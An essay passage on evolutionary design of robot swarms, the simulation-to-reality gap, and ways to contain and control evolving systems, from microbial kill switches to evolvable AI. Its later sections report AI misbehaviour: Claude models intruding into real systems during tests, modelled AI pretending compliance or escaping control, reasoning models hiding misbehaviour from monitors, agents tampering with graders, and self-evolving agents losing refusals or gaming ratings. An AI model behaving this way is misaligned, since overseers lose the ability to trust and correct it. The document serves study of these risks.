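The experts were five doctoral students with about two years' experience of swarm robotics. Each invented one task, solved a second in any way they chose and solved a third using the modules. They had four hours for each solution. The automatic methods had 200,000 simulations per task, which took about two hours and 20 minutes on 400 processor cores. Neither the experts nor the automatic methods could revise a controller after trying it on the physical robots.

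The swarm then performed each task ten times with each method's controller, for two minutes at a time:

| Task | Results on the physical robots |
|---|---|
| Gather in a shelter that is open on one side | Constrained experts and Vanilla did best. EvoStick's network failed to transfer from simulation |
| Cover as large an area as possible while staying connected | Constrained experts and EvoStick did best |
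| Cover the arena except for three black areas | All four methods were within a few centimetres of each other |
| Cover a white square and the edge of a black circle | EvoStick did significantly worse than the others and failed completely in four of its ten runs |
| Gather on a black circle | Vanilla was slightly ahead of both groups of experts and significantly ahead of EvoStick |

Across all five tasks, the constrained experts ranked first and Vanilla second. EvoStick and the free experts ranked significantly lower. The free experts' programs had scored well in simulation, so the reality gap affected hand-written software too. The free experts' low ranking surprised the researchers, who had expected people to do best when nothing limited their creativity.

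Vanilla and the constrained experts used the same modules, so Francesca and colleagues attributed Vanilla's lower rank to its simple search. For the 2015 study, they replaced that search with one that works in rounds, sampling new combinations of modules close to those that survived the previous round. They tested the new method, Chocolate, on the same five tasks. It ranked significantly above the constrained experts, who again ranked above Vanilla.

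Chocolate's search is much like evolution, since successful designs give rise to similar ones. EvoStick and Chocolate both select among variants by their scores in simulation, and they differ mainly in what each can vary.

### Bias and variance

Francesca and colleagues explain the advantage of modules by analogy with the bias-variance trade-off in statistics. When someone fits a curve to noisy data and uses it to predict a new point, the expected squared error is

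bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the difference between the true value and the average prediction over many possible data sets. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one data set to another. A straight line is badly biased if the true relationship is curved, but it has low variance. A very flexible curve has little bias but high variance, because it also fits the noise in the data.

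In the analogy, the simulator is the data set and the physical world is the new point. A neural network can produce a huge range of movements, including some that score well only because the simulator is wrong. Twelve modules can produce far fewer, so a search is less likely to find movements that rely on the simulator's errors, but the modules may also be unable to produce the best behaviour.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose that a controller's score in simulation is its real score plus an independent error, and that both follow a normal distribution. Real scores average 50, with a standard deviation of 5. The errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 for a wide range of designs and 2 for a narrow one. An engineer tries 1,000 random controllers in simulation and picks the best. On average, its scores will be:

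| Range of designs | In simulation | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | 86 | 57 |
| Narrow | 67 | 65 |
| Narrow, with modules that suit the task badly (average real score 40) | 57 | 55 |

The wide range does much better than the narrow one in simulation but clearly worse in reality. The last row shows the drawback of bias. With the wrong modules, the narrow range loses its advantage, even though the simulation predicts its real score almost exactly.

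EvoStick is a basic method, so a better evolutionary algorithm might have transferred more successfully. To test this, Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) tried three more advanced methods, in several versions, on five tasks for 20 e-pucks (*Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*). They ran every method ten times on each task, with the usual precautions of adding noise to the simulation and varying the starting conditions. They also included Chocolate and a controller that moves robots at random.

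| Controllers | In simulation | On the physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved networks, all methods | About as good as Chocolate, sometimes better | At most marginally better than random movement |
| Chocolate | Significantly better than random movement | A smaller drop, and significantly better than all evolved networks |
| Random movement | Worst | Almost unchanged |

The advanced methods were not noticeably better than EvoStick, even in simulation. The results for the random-movement controller support the bias-variance account. No search had adapted this controller to the simulator, and it scored about the same in simulation and on real robots, so the simulator must be reasonably accurate about how robots move. This is weaker evidence that the simulator is accurate about the sensors that detect neighbours, since a robot moving at random barely uses them.

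Hasselmann and colleagues also saw what went wrong. Simulated robots slid along walls and past each other, while real ones got stuck and formed clusters. The evolved robots often drove in orderly circles in simulation, but some real robots drove squashed, irregular ones, probably because their sensors and motors differed slightly. IRIDIA, the laboratory where the group works, gives the example of robots that must travel between two areas. Evolution may find a circular path that touches both, an elegant solution in simulation, but a real robot that turns slightly more sharply will drive a smaller circle and may miss one of the areas.

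But the number of possible designs cannot be the whole explanation. Some of the evolved networks had an extra layer of neurons, so they could produce more varied behaviour, yet they did about as well as the simpler ones. In the 2014 task of covering an area while staying connected, Vanilla's performance dropped more than EvoStick's in the move to physical robots. The modules also contain human knowledge, because people who knew the robots wrote them and included obstacle avoidance in every behaviour except stopping. To separate the effect of this knowledge from the effect of having fewer possible designs, someone would have to restrict the networks just as severely without adding any human knowledge.

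Searching a wide range of designs can also produce good behaviour on a physical robot. Lehman and colleagues describe a six-legged robot for which Antoine Cully and his collaborators evolved a large collection of different gaits in simulation. When the robot was damaged, it physically tried some of these gaits and found a working one in under two minutes. The collection was varied enough to include a gait in which the robot turned over and walked on its elbows, with no foot touching the ground. The wide search did no harm here because the robot selected its gait through physical trials.

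### Objections to the experiments

Francesca and colleagues acknowledge that five students from one laboratory cannot represent all swarm engineers. All five also co-wrote both studies. To justify choosing students, IRIDIA counted 72 of its own papers in which doctoral students had programmed the swarm and only two in which postdoctoral researchers had. This makes the students typical of research practice, but a company that depended on a swarm would probably give its engineers more than four hours and let them test on real robots. The experiment did not allow such tests, so it compared people with automatic methods while denying people one of the main ways they correct their mistakes.

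The order of the work may also have favoured the modules. Every expert worked freely on the first day and with the modules on the second, so some of the improvement could come from practice with the simulator and the procedure. The researchers did not retest the freely written programs in 2015, so the conclusion that Chocolate also beats them comes from combining two separate rankings.

The tasks were chosen more fairly than in most such studies. The experts who invented the tasks did not know which modules were available, and the researchers did not adapt Vanilla or EvoStick to them. However, the rules allowed only black or white patches on a grey floor, a few obstacles and one lamp. The modules respond to exactly these features, because both the rules and the modules reflect what an e-puck can sense. A task that required robots to count objects or exchange messages might have put the modules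 in the same position as the last row in the invented example.

Each method also contributed only one controller per task in the 2014 and 2015 studies. Ten runs of one controller show how reliable that controller is, but not how good the method's next controller would be. The 2021 study ran each automatic method ten times per task and again found a large advantage for Chocolate over evolved networks. It did not include human experts, so the comparison with people still depends on the earlier studies.

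Even the same controller can transfer well one time and badly the next. Vanilla's controller for the shelter task performed satisfactorily on the physical robots in 2014. By the time the researchers tested it again for the 2015 study, they had rebuilt the arena and updated the robots' software, and the batteries had aged. This time they found a significant difference between simulation and reality.

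### Newer mixtures of design and search

Hasselmann points out in a thesis that writing modules takes expertise in swarm robotics, while neuroevolution needs little. Hasselmann looks for a method as robust as modular design and as versatile as neuroevolution. Garzón Ramos, Pagnozzi and colleagues (2025) extended the modular approach to harder design problems with two criteria, using the same type of search as Chocolate. Garzón Ramos told Advanced Science News, in *Autonomous robot swarms come together to perform a variety of missions*, that the aim was to design swarms that perform several tasks in sequence, with each task as a separate criterion.

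Language models can also write control programs for groups of robots, as *GenSwarm* (2025) describes. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), the most successful systems for arranging robots in formations use the model to produce a fixed program or plan, which conventional controllers then carry out. Systems that use the model to choose each robot's next move do much worse among obstacles or with more than a handful of robots. The models make errors in spatial arithmetic and misread geometric instructions, and the amount of text they must process grows quickly with the number of robots.

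A fixed program is also easier to test, because it does not change between testing and use. But in some early experiments where a separate model controlled each robot, the robots drifted towards the middle of the group instead of taking positions around its edge. As with Reynolds's birds, the instructions for each robot did not determine what the group would do, although here the result was a failure.

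*Evolved robots are born to run and refuse to die* (Northwestern University, 2026) describes physical modules, each a small robot, and a search that evolves ways of joining several into a larger body. The resulting machines bound, undulate and turn themselves upright after a fall. When one breaks apart, the pieces keep rolling or crawling and can rejoin the rest. That ability depends heavily on the designers' decision to give every module the means to move by itself. Finding out how much evolution adds would require breaking both evolved bodies and bodies that engineers had assembled from the same modules, then comparing how well they recover.

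## Keeping evolving systems within limits

An evolved system can stop adapting before anyone uses it or keep adapting during use. The ST5 group ended its search before it built an antenna, so the design that flew was the one that had passed the tests. A frozen system like this can still fail in a setting its testers never tried, but limits on its evolution matter only during the search. An agent that rewrites its own code or stores lessons from its work may, after a month, differ from the system that people tested, so its limits have to stay in place for as long as it runs.

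Evolution can continue even when each product is frozen. If developers keep copying and altering the frozen systems that attract the most users, selection continues among the products.

### Containment

Thomas Ray contained Tierra's programs by running them on a virtual machine, a computer that exists only as software. The programs, including the parasites, use that machine's instruction set. A real processor cannot run them, so a program copied out of Tierra would be inert data. Ray later let the programs travel across a network, but only between computers that ran the same virtual machine.

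Tierra's virtual machine contains its programs whatever they evolve to do, provided it has no flaw, so Ray did not have to predict or understand them. This works well partly because the programs have no job outside Tierra. An agent that repairs software or answers email needs access to real files and networks, and each connection weakens the containment.

People can also leave a gap in a system's limits by mistake. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

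### Dependence

Biologists who engineer microbes expect some to escape, so they have tried to build microbes that cannot survive if they do. One approach is a kill switch, a set of genes that produces a toxin under chosen conditions. Stirling and colleagues (2017), in *Rational Design of Evolutionarily Stable Microbial Kill Switches*, gave the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* a kill switch activated by cold, so the bacteria live in a warm body and die when they leave it. The other approach is to make the microbe depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature. Rovner and colleagues (2015), in *Recoded organisms engineered to depend on synthetic amino acids*, altered three essential genes of *E. coli* so that the cell can make working proteins from them only when supplied with an artificial amino acid.

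The usual measure of success is the escape rate, the fraction of cells that survive where they should die. Guidance from the US National Institutes of Health sets a limit of 1 in 10<sup>8</sup>. Even at that rate, an industrial culture, which can hold 10<sup>12</sup> cells, would produce 10,000 escapees.

| Safeguard | Escape rate | Escapees among 10<sup>12</sup> cells |
|---|---|---|
| US guideline | 1 in 10<sup>8</sup> | 10,000 |
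| Cold-activated kill switch, after ten days in the mammalian gut | Below 1 in 10<sup>5</sup> | Fewer than 10 million |
| Three genes that need an artificial amino acid | None found among about 10<sup>11</sup> cells | Up to about 30 |

The last figure comes from the rule for clean trials. None of the 10<sup>11</sup> cells escaped, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 10<sup>11</sup>. The rows are only roughly comparable because an animal's gut is a harder test than a laboratory culture.

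Kill switches are likely to let more cells escape than dependence on a supplied nutrient does, because more mutations can defeat them. Almost any mutation that breaks the toxin gene frees the cell, while a cell that can't make a nutrient needs a mutation that restores the lost function, and far fewer mutations do that. If the switch also slows growth slightly, cells with a broken switch spread even before any escape. Stirling and colleagues therefore screened many versions of their switch for stability, and the ones they kept still worked after at least 140 generations.

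Several dependences are much safer than one if they fail independently. If a cell has one chance in a million of overcoming each of two dependences, it has one chance in 10<sup>12</sup> of overcoming both. But a single mutation may defeat them all. In Rovner's bacteria, a change to one of the molecules that carry ordinary amino acids could let the cell fill every altered position without the artificial amino acid, so the team also deleted some of the genes for those molecules.

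How well escaped cells survive can matter more than how many escape. Ten thousand cells may die out if they compete poorly with wild bacteria, but a single vigorous cell can found a population.

### Constrained search

Designers can also build limits into the search itself. In minimal criterion coevolution, which Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2017, simulated robots and mazes evolve together without a score to maximise. A robot may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one robot solves it. This produces a growing variety of mazes and of robots that can solve them. A designer could add a safety check to the criterion, so that only variants that pass it reproduce.

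This limits which variants reproduce, but the search still has to run a variant to find out whether it passes. Running a bad variant is harmless in a simulated maze but can cause expensive damage to a robot. Ecoffet and colleagues propose two benchmarks for the harder problem of avoiding unwanted results during the search itself. In one, a search must find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that hits a wall. In the other, it must find good examples for a given list of categories without producing any good example for a list of forbidden categories.

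Methods for safe exploration avoid bad trials by assuming that similar settings behave similarly. Suppose a robot walks with a stride of 20 cm and scores 0.8 for stability, and that it may fall over if its score is below 0.5. If stability changes by at most 0.1 per centimetre of stride, then every stride within (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.1 = 3 cm of the current one is safe. The engineer can try 23 cm, and if the robot scores 0.7 there, strides of up to 25 cm are safe too. The search can keep spreading outwards without a fall, but it will never discover an excellent stride of 40 cm if unstable strides lie in between.

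The method is only as reliable as its assumed limit on how fast stability can change. Sheth and colleagues similarly suggest keeping open-ended systems close to known safe behaviour, but the assumption is doubtful for evolved programs. In Avida, a single mutation can change behaviour drastically. A rule against large fitness losses would also have removed the harmful mutant whose offspring was the first in its lineage to perform EQU.

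A person can block a learning agent's harmful actions. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders and colleagues (2018) had a person watch an agent play Atari games for about four hours and block disastrous moves, then trained a program to imitate the person's decisions. This prevented all disasters where they were simple to recognise. In harder cases it reduced their number, but the agent found situations in which the program failed to recognise a disaster.

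### Continued selection by people

Animal breeders keep control by choosing the parents in every generation, and in interactive evolution people do the same with programs. Picbreeder's users bred pictures this way. Ecoffet and colleagues hope that people could also steer a search away from harm, but they note that this takes a lot of human effort. The Avida populations rewarded for all nine functions each tried an average of 12.2 million genotypes. A person judging one genotype per second would need about 420 eight-hour days per population. Earlier work has made the search more efficient by combining human choices with an automatic preference for novelty. Another option is to train a model of human preferences and use it to make the selections, but then the population evolves to suit the model.

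The best-known evidence that breeding can change behaviour comes from silver foxes. Dmitry Belyaev began the experiment in Siberia in 1959 and chose the parents only for how they reacted to people. Lyudmila Trut (1999) reports in *Early Canid Domestication* that the breeders let no more than about 5% of the males and 20% of the females reproduce. The tamest class, foxes that seek out human contact, made up 18% of pups by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth, and 70–80% by the time of the report. The foxes also developed floppy ears, curly tails and white patches, although the breeders had not selected for these traits.

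Lord and colleagues (2020) dispute part of this account in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. The founding animals descended from foxes that Canadian fur farmers had bred since the nineteenth century, and some farm foxes already had such patches before Belyaev began. The experiment therefore did not start with wild animals, and it is weak evidence that selection for tameness produces the other traits. The foxes did become tamer, but the speed of that change is a poor guide to other populations, because selection can only act on the variation present in a population, and these foxes may well have started with plenty.

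Belyaev's team also controlled every mating of its foxes. Ecoffet and colleagues contrast the foxes with organisms that people released. Cane toads spread through Australia and did great damage without solving the problem they were brought in to solve, and "killer bees" resulted from an attempt to increase honey production. Once these animals bred on their own, their environment determined which of them reproduced.

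### Evolvable AI

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry made the same distinction for AI in 2026. According to The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can evolve. In their "breeder" scenarios, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, while in their "ecosystem" scenarios, selection comes from an open environment. The Darwin Gödel Machine fits the breeder scenario because its researchers defined the score and ran the archive. Tierra is closer to an ecosystem.

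Such AI could evolve much faster than organisms, because it could pass on what it had learned and improve itself by design instead of waiting for lucky mutations. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three therefore want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under central human control that is "absolute and complete". The figures for microbes show why someone would want this, since even a small escape is enough for something that multiplies, but they also suggest how hard such control would be to achieve.

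The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but thinks Müller, Steels and Szathmáry exaggerate how close it is. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) invokes the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle answers the objection that nobody can be sure of the danger, but it does not show that complete central control is cost-effective. Most of the disagreement about policy is likely to be over whether it is.

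It is also unclear when a breeder scenario turns into an ecosystem. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) point out that regulators cannot act on the distinction without a repeatable way to measure it. They propose assessing whether the whole system around a model can evolve, in addition to the usual checks on the model.

### When dependence favours helpful AI

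Dependence could restrain AI too, if AI systems needed people to multiply. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, examine this idea with a mathematical model. In the model, each AI lineage consists of many instances that share weights and infrastructure. An instance either serves people, which takes up a fraction c of the resources it could have used to copy itself, or acts only for itself. Lo and Zhao call serving people aligned behaviour, whatever goals the system may have.

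In each generation there is a probability p of a shock, such as a fault in the shared weights, that hits every instance in a lineage at once. People then restore some of them. They restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their help. Instances may also be able to restore themselves, and a is their capacity to do so divided by the human capacity. If people give no other rewards and s is above one half, the share of aligned behaviour under which a lineage grows fastest in the long run is

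p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a) / (2s − 1),

or zero if the result is negative, and one if it is above one. Service is a kind of insurance. It costs a lineage growth in ordinary times and pays off after a shock, so the best lineages mix the two behaviours. With a shock in 2% of generations and a cost of 10%, the formula gives:

| Accuracy of human help (s) | Self-restoration relative to human help (a) | Aligned share |
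|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0% |

Dependence on people is not enough to keep evolving AI within limits, because even AI that cannot restore itself at all evolves to ignore people if they misdirect 15% of their help.

Both conditions can weaken over time. If the AI population grows tenfold while the total amount of human help stays fixed, a rises tenfold without any new technology. With perfect accuracy, raising a from 0.02 to 0.2 reduces the aligned share from 18% to almost nothing. If lineages can invest in their own recovery, they switch abruptly from serving people to looking after themselves once that investment benefits them more. Checking which systems deserve help also takes effort from the people who do it, while everyone may enjoy the benefits. When the benefits are fully shared, selection among people removes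 those who check.

Some alignment may survive, but too little for people to thrive. In one version of the model, human help grows with the human population and AI can recover without it. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, with different sequences of shocks. In 52% of them, alignment took ten human generations or fewer to reach the level that sustains human growth. When AI cannot restore itself at all, it never drives humanity to extinction in the model, because the AI population collapses as people become too few to repair it.

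### Penalties that favour pretence

In Lo and Zhao's model, people can also restrict the copying of any system they judge to be self-directed. This makes the limit part of the selection criterion, as Ofria's test was. This part of the model has no shocks and includes four types of AI. Self-directed systems accept the restriction, and compliant systems really serve people. A third type uses resources to look compliant, and a fourth uses them to copy itself outside human control. The evaluators misjudge self-directed and compliant systems in a fraction ε of cases.

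In Lo and Zhao's example, service costs 10% of growth, pretence 15% and escape 20%, and ε is 10%. The growth of each type, relative to a system with no costs or penalties, is:

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Pretending | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

Real compliance wins only when the penalty is between about 12.3% and 55.6%. A weaker one does not make up for the cost of service. A stronger one hurts compliant systems whenever the evaluators misjudge them, while the pretenders never pay it. The upper limit is

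(d − c) / (ε(1 − c)),

where d is the cost of pretence or escape, whichever is cheaper. If the evaluators halved their error rate to 5%, the upper limit would rise above 100% and no penalty would be too harsh. If pretence cost no more than service, no penalty would work at all. An overseer in this model therefore gains more from better evaluation, or from making pretence expensive, than from harsher punishment.

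Real systems have shown both kinds of evasion. In 2025, Bowen Baker, who had led the hide-and-seek experiment, and others reported that reasoning models strongly penalised for misbehaviour in their written reasoning learned to hide it and kept misbehaving. Lo and Zhao also cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI with roughly 1,200 agents. The agents spent much of their effort understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into the company Hugging Face. This case shows that agents can attempt such things, but not that harsh penalties caused them to.

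Even real compliance may fade when control ends. If serving people reduces a system's reproduction by 5% per AI generation, with no offsetting advantage, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation, the ratio of aligned to self-directed systems falls to 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8%, of its starting value. Where human help still favours some alignment, the decline can be much slower and easier to miss. In three simulated cases, the average aligned share was still at least 87% one human generation after control ended, although it was falling towards 48%, 20% and 38%.

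Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody knows how to estimate most of the quantities. The model also assumes that aligned activity makes the human population grow and self-directed activity makes it shrink. Its most useful result is that help or punishment shapes AI only to the extent that people can tell which systems deserve it. This result does not depend on the exact numbers.

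### Misevolution

Experiments on agents that modify themselves already show limits weakening over much shorter periods. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself. They studied agents that retrain their own model, store memories, build tools, or rearrange the steps of their work.

One coding agent solved software tasks for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had worked. When it was given these strategies, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, even though the underlying model had not changed. In another system, an automatic search improved the sequence of steps for writing code, and refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new sequence looked harmless. It made three attempts at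 each task and merged them, but the merging step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful one.

Models that retrained themselves declined gradually, but decline could also be sudden. A simulated customer service agent behaved well for about 50 rounds, and an inspector who approved it at that point would have had no warning of what followed. The agent then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings.

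Simple remedies only partly helped. When the researchers told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate recovered to 66.9%. An instruction to watch for safety when merging answers raised the other system's refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%.

These results come from particular agents and fixed sets of requests, so they don't give a general rate of decline, and some don't measure decline at all. Shao and colleagues found that agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, across eight models and 25 test cases. This shows that the agents were careless, but not that they had become less safe, because there was no earlier, safer state to compare them with. The evidence of decline is stronger for memory. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that safety fell consistently over as many as 800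 steps, even when agents learned only from harmless tasks. Experience focused on carrying out tasks reduced safety the most.

These searches did not reward harm, but the agents improved at finishing tasks, and refusal never helped with that. Avida populations likewise soon lost computations that the environment had stopped rewarding. The mechanisms differ, since mutation destroys unused code in Avida while the agents accumulated reasons to act. Either way, a limit that adaptation does not reward needs some other protection, such as being placed in a part of the system that the agent cannot change.

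### Safeguards that evolve too

If agents keep changing, fixed safeguards may fall behind. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, describe EVOLVE, a system that writes new safeguards while an agent works. It does this in four stages:

1. It analyses what the agent is about to do and, if it finds a new kind of risk, writes a small program to check for it.
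2. It looks for similar programs in its library and combines them with the new one.
3. A separate auditor inspects the program for flaws before anything can use it.
4. The system repairs faulty programs and changes the agent's plan if it is unsafe.

EVOLVE distinguished safe from unsafe behaviour better than four existing methods on three sets of test cases, with every language model tested. The audit was essential because, on average, more than 20% of the new safeguards had security flaws of their own. In programming tasks with one model, the audit reduced the share of flawed safeguards from 44.78% to 8.20%.

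A language model judged which safeguards were flawed, so it may have missed the same flaws as the auditor. The remaining 8.20% also matters more in a library than in a single product, because later safeguards inherit from earlier ones. The agents did not evolve alongside the safeguards, so the experiment does not show whether EVOLVE could keep up with evolving agents like those Shao and colleagues studied.

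*SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) improves an agent's safety instructions and then trains the agent to follow them. The system edits the instructions one component at a time, tests each edit against the previous version on the same tasks, and rejects it if safety or useful work suffers. It keeps a record so that people can undo any change. For one small model, a harm score on a standard benchmark fell from 56.45 to 12.27, and refusals of harmful requests rose from 28.98% to 83.83%. The system selected partly for safety, which probably explains much of the contrast with misevolution. Because this selection relies on internal tests, harms that the tests miss can still evolve.

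### Safety first or discovery first

Sheth and colleagues argue that safety research should come before deployment because improving any two of safety, novelty and speed makes the third worse. Their example is the market for add-on skills that grew around OpenClaw. Within 60 days, the software reportedly had more than 300,000 users and the market had more than 5,400 skills. An audit of the market found 512 vulnerabilities.

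The argument for open-ended search is that specifying a goal in advance puts some discoveries out of reach. Ecoffet and colleagues note that AI researchers took many years to recognise the potential of deep neural networks, so a search that backed only ideas that looked promising might have dropped them. They compare two societies trying to develop a technology. One lets scientists study anything and share everything, while in the other a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell each other. The second would probably make much slower progress, but the first might publish instructions for making a weapon. Ecoffet and colleagues do not claim to know the best arrangement between the two.

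The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Sheth and colleagues do not want to restrict open-ended research in general, and they accept weaker guarantees in art and games than in medicine or robotics. Developers can also get much of the benefit of discovery without deploying the process that makes the discoveries. Google, for example, put to use a short, fixed formula that AlphaEvolve's search had found.

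The three-way conflict is also less strict than Sheth and colleagues present it. They illustrate it but do not prove it. One exception is the damaged six-legged robot, which recovered quickly because an earlier search had collected a great variety of gaits, so more novelty made the robot more reliable.

The conflict is real when the search has to run in the world. Layzell's circuits could become radios only because they evolved among real radio signals, and an assistant that learns its user's habits cannot do all of its learning beforehand. For such systems, Sheth and colleagues suggest a budget for how much each result may differ from the last, so that people have time to examine it. The budget would have to count changes in behaviour, because a large change in behaviour can follow from a small change in memory. The customer service agent adopted its new rule after only one refund and one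 good rating, which would hardly have registered in a count of changes to its memory.
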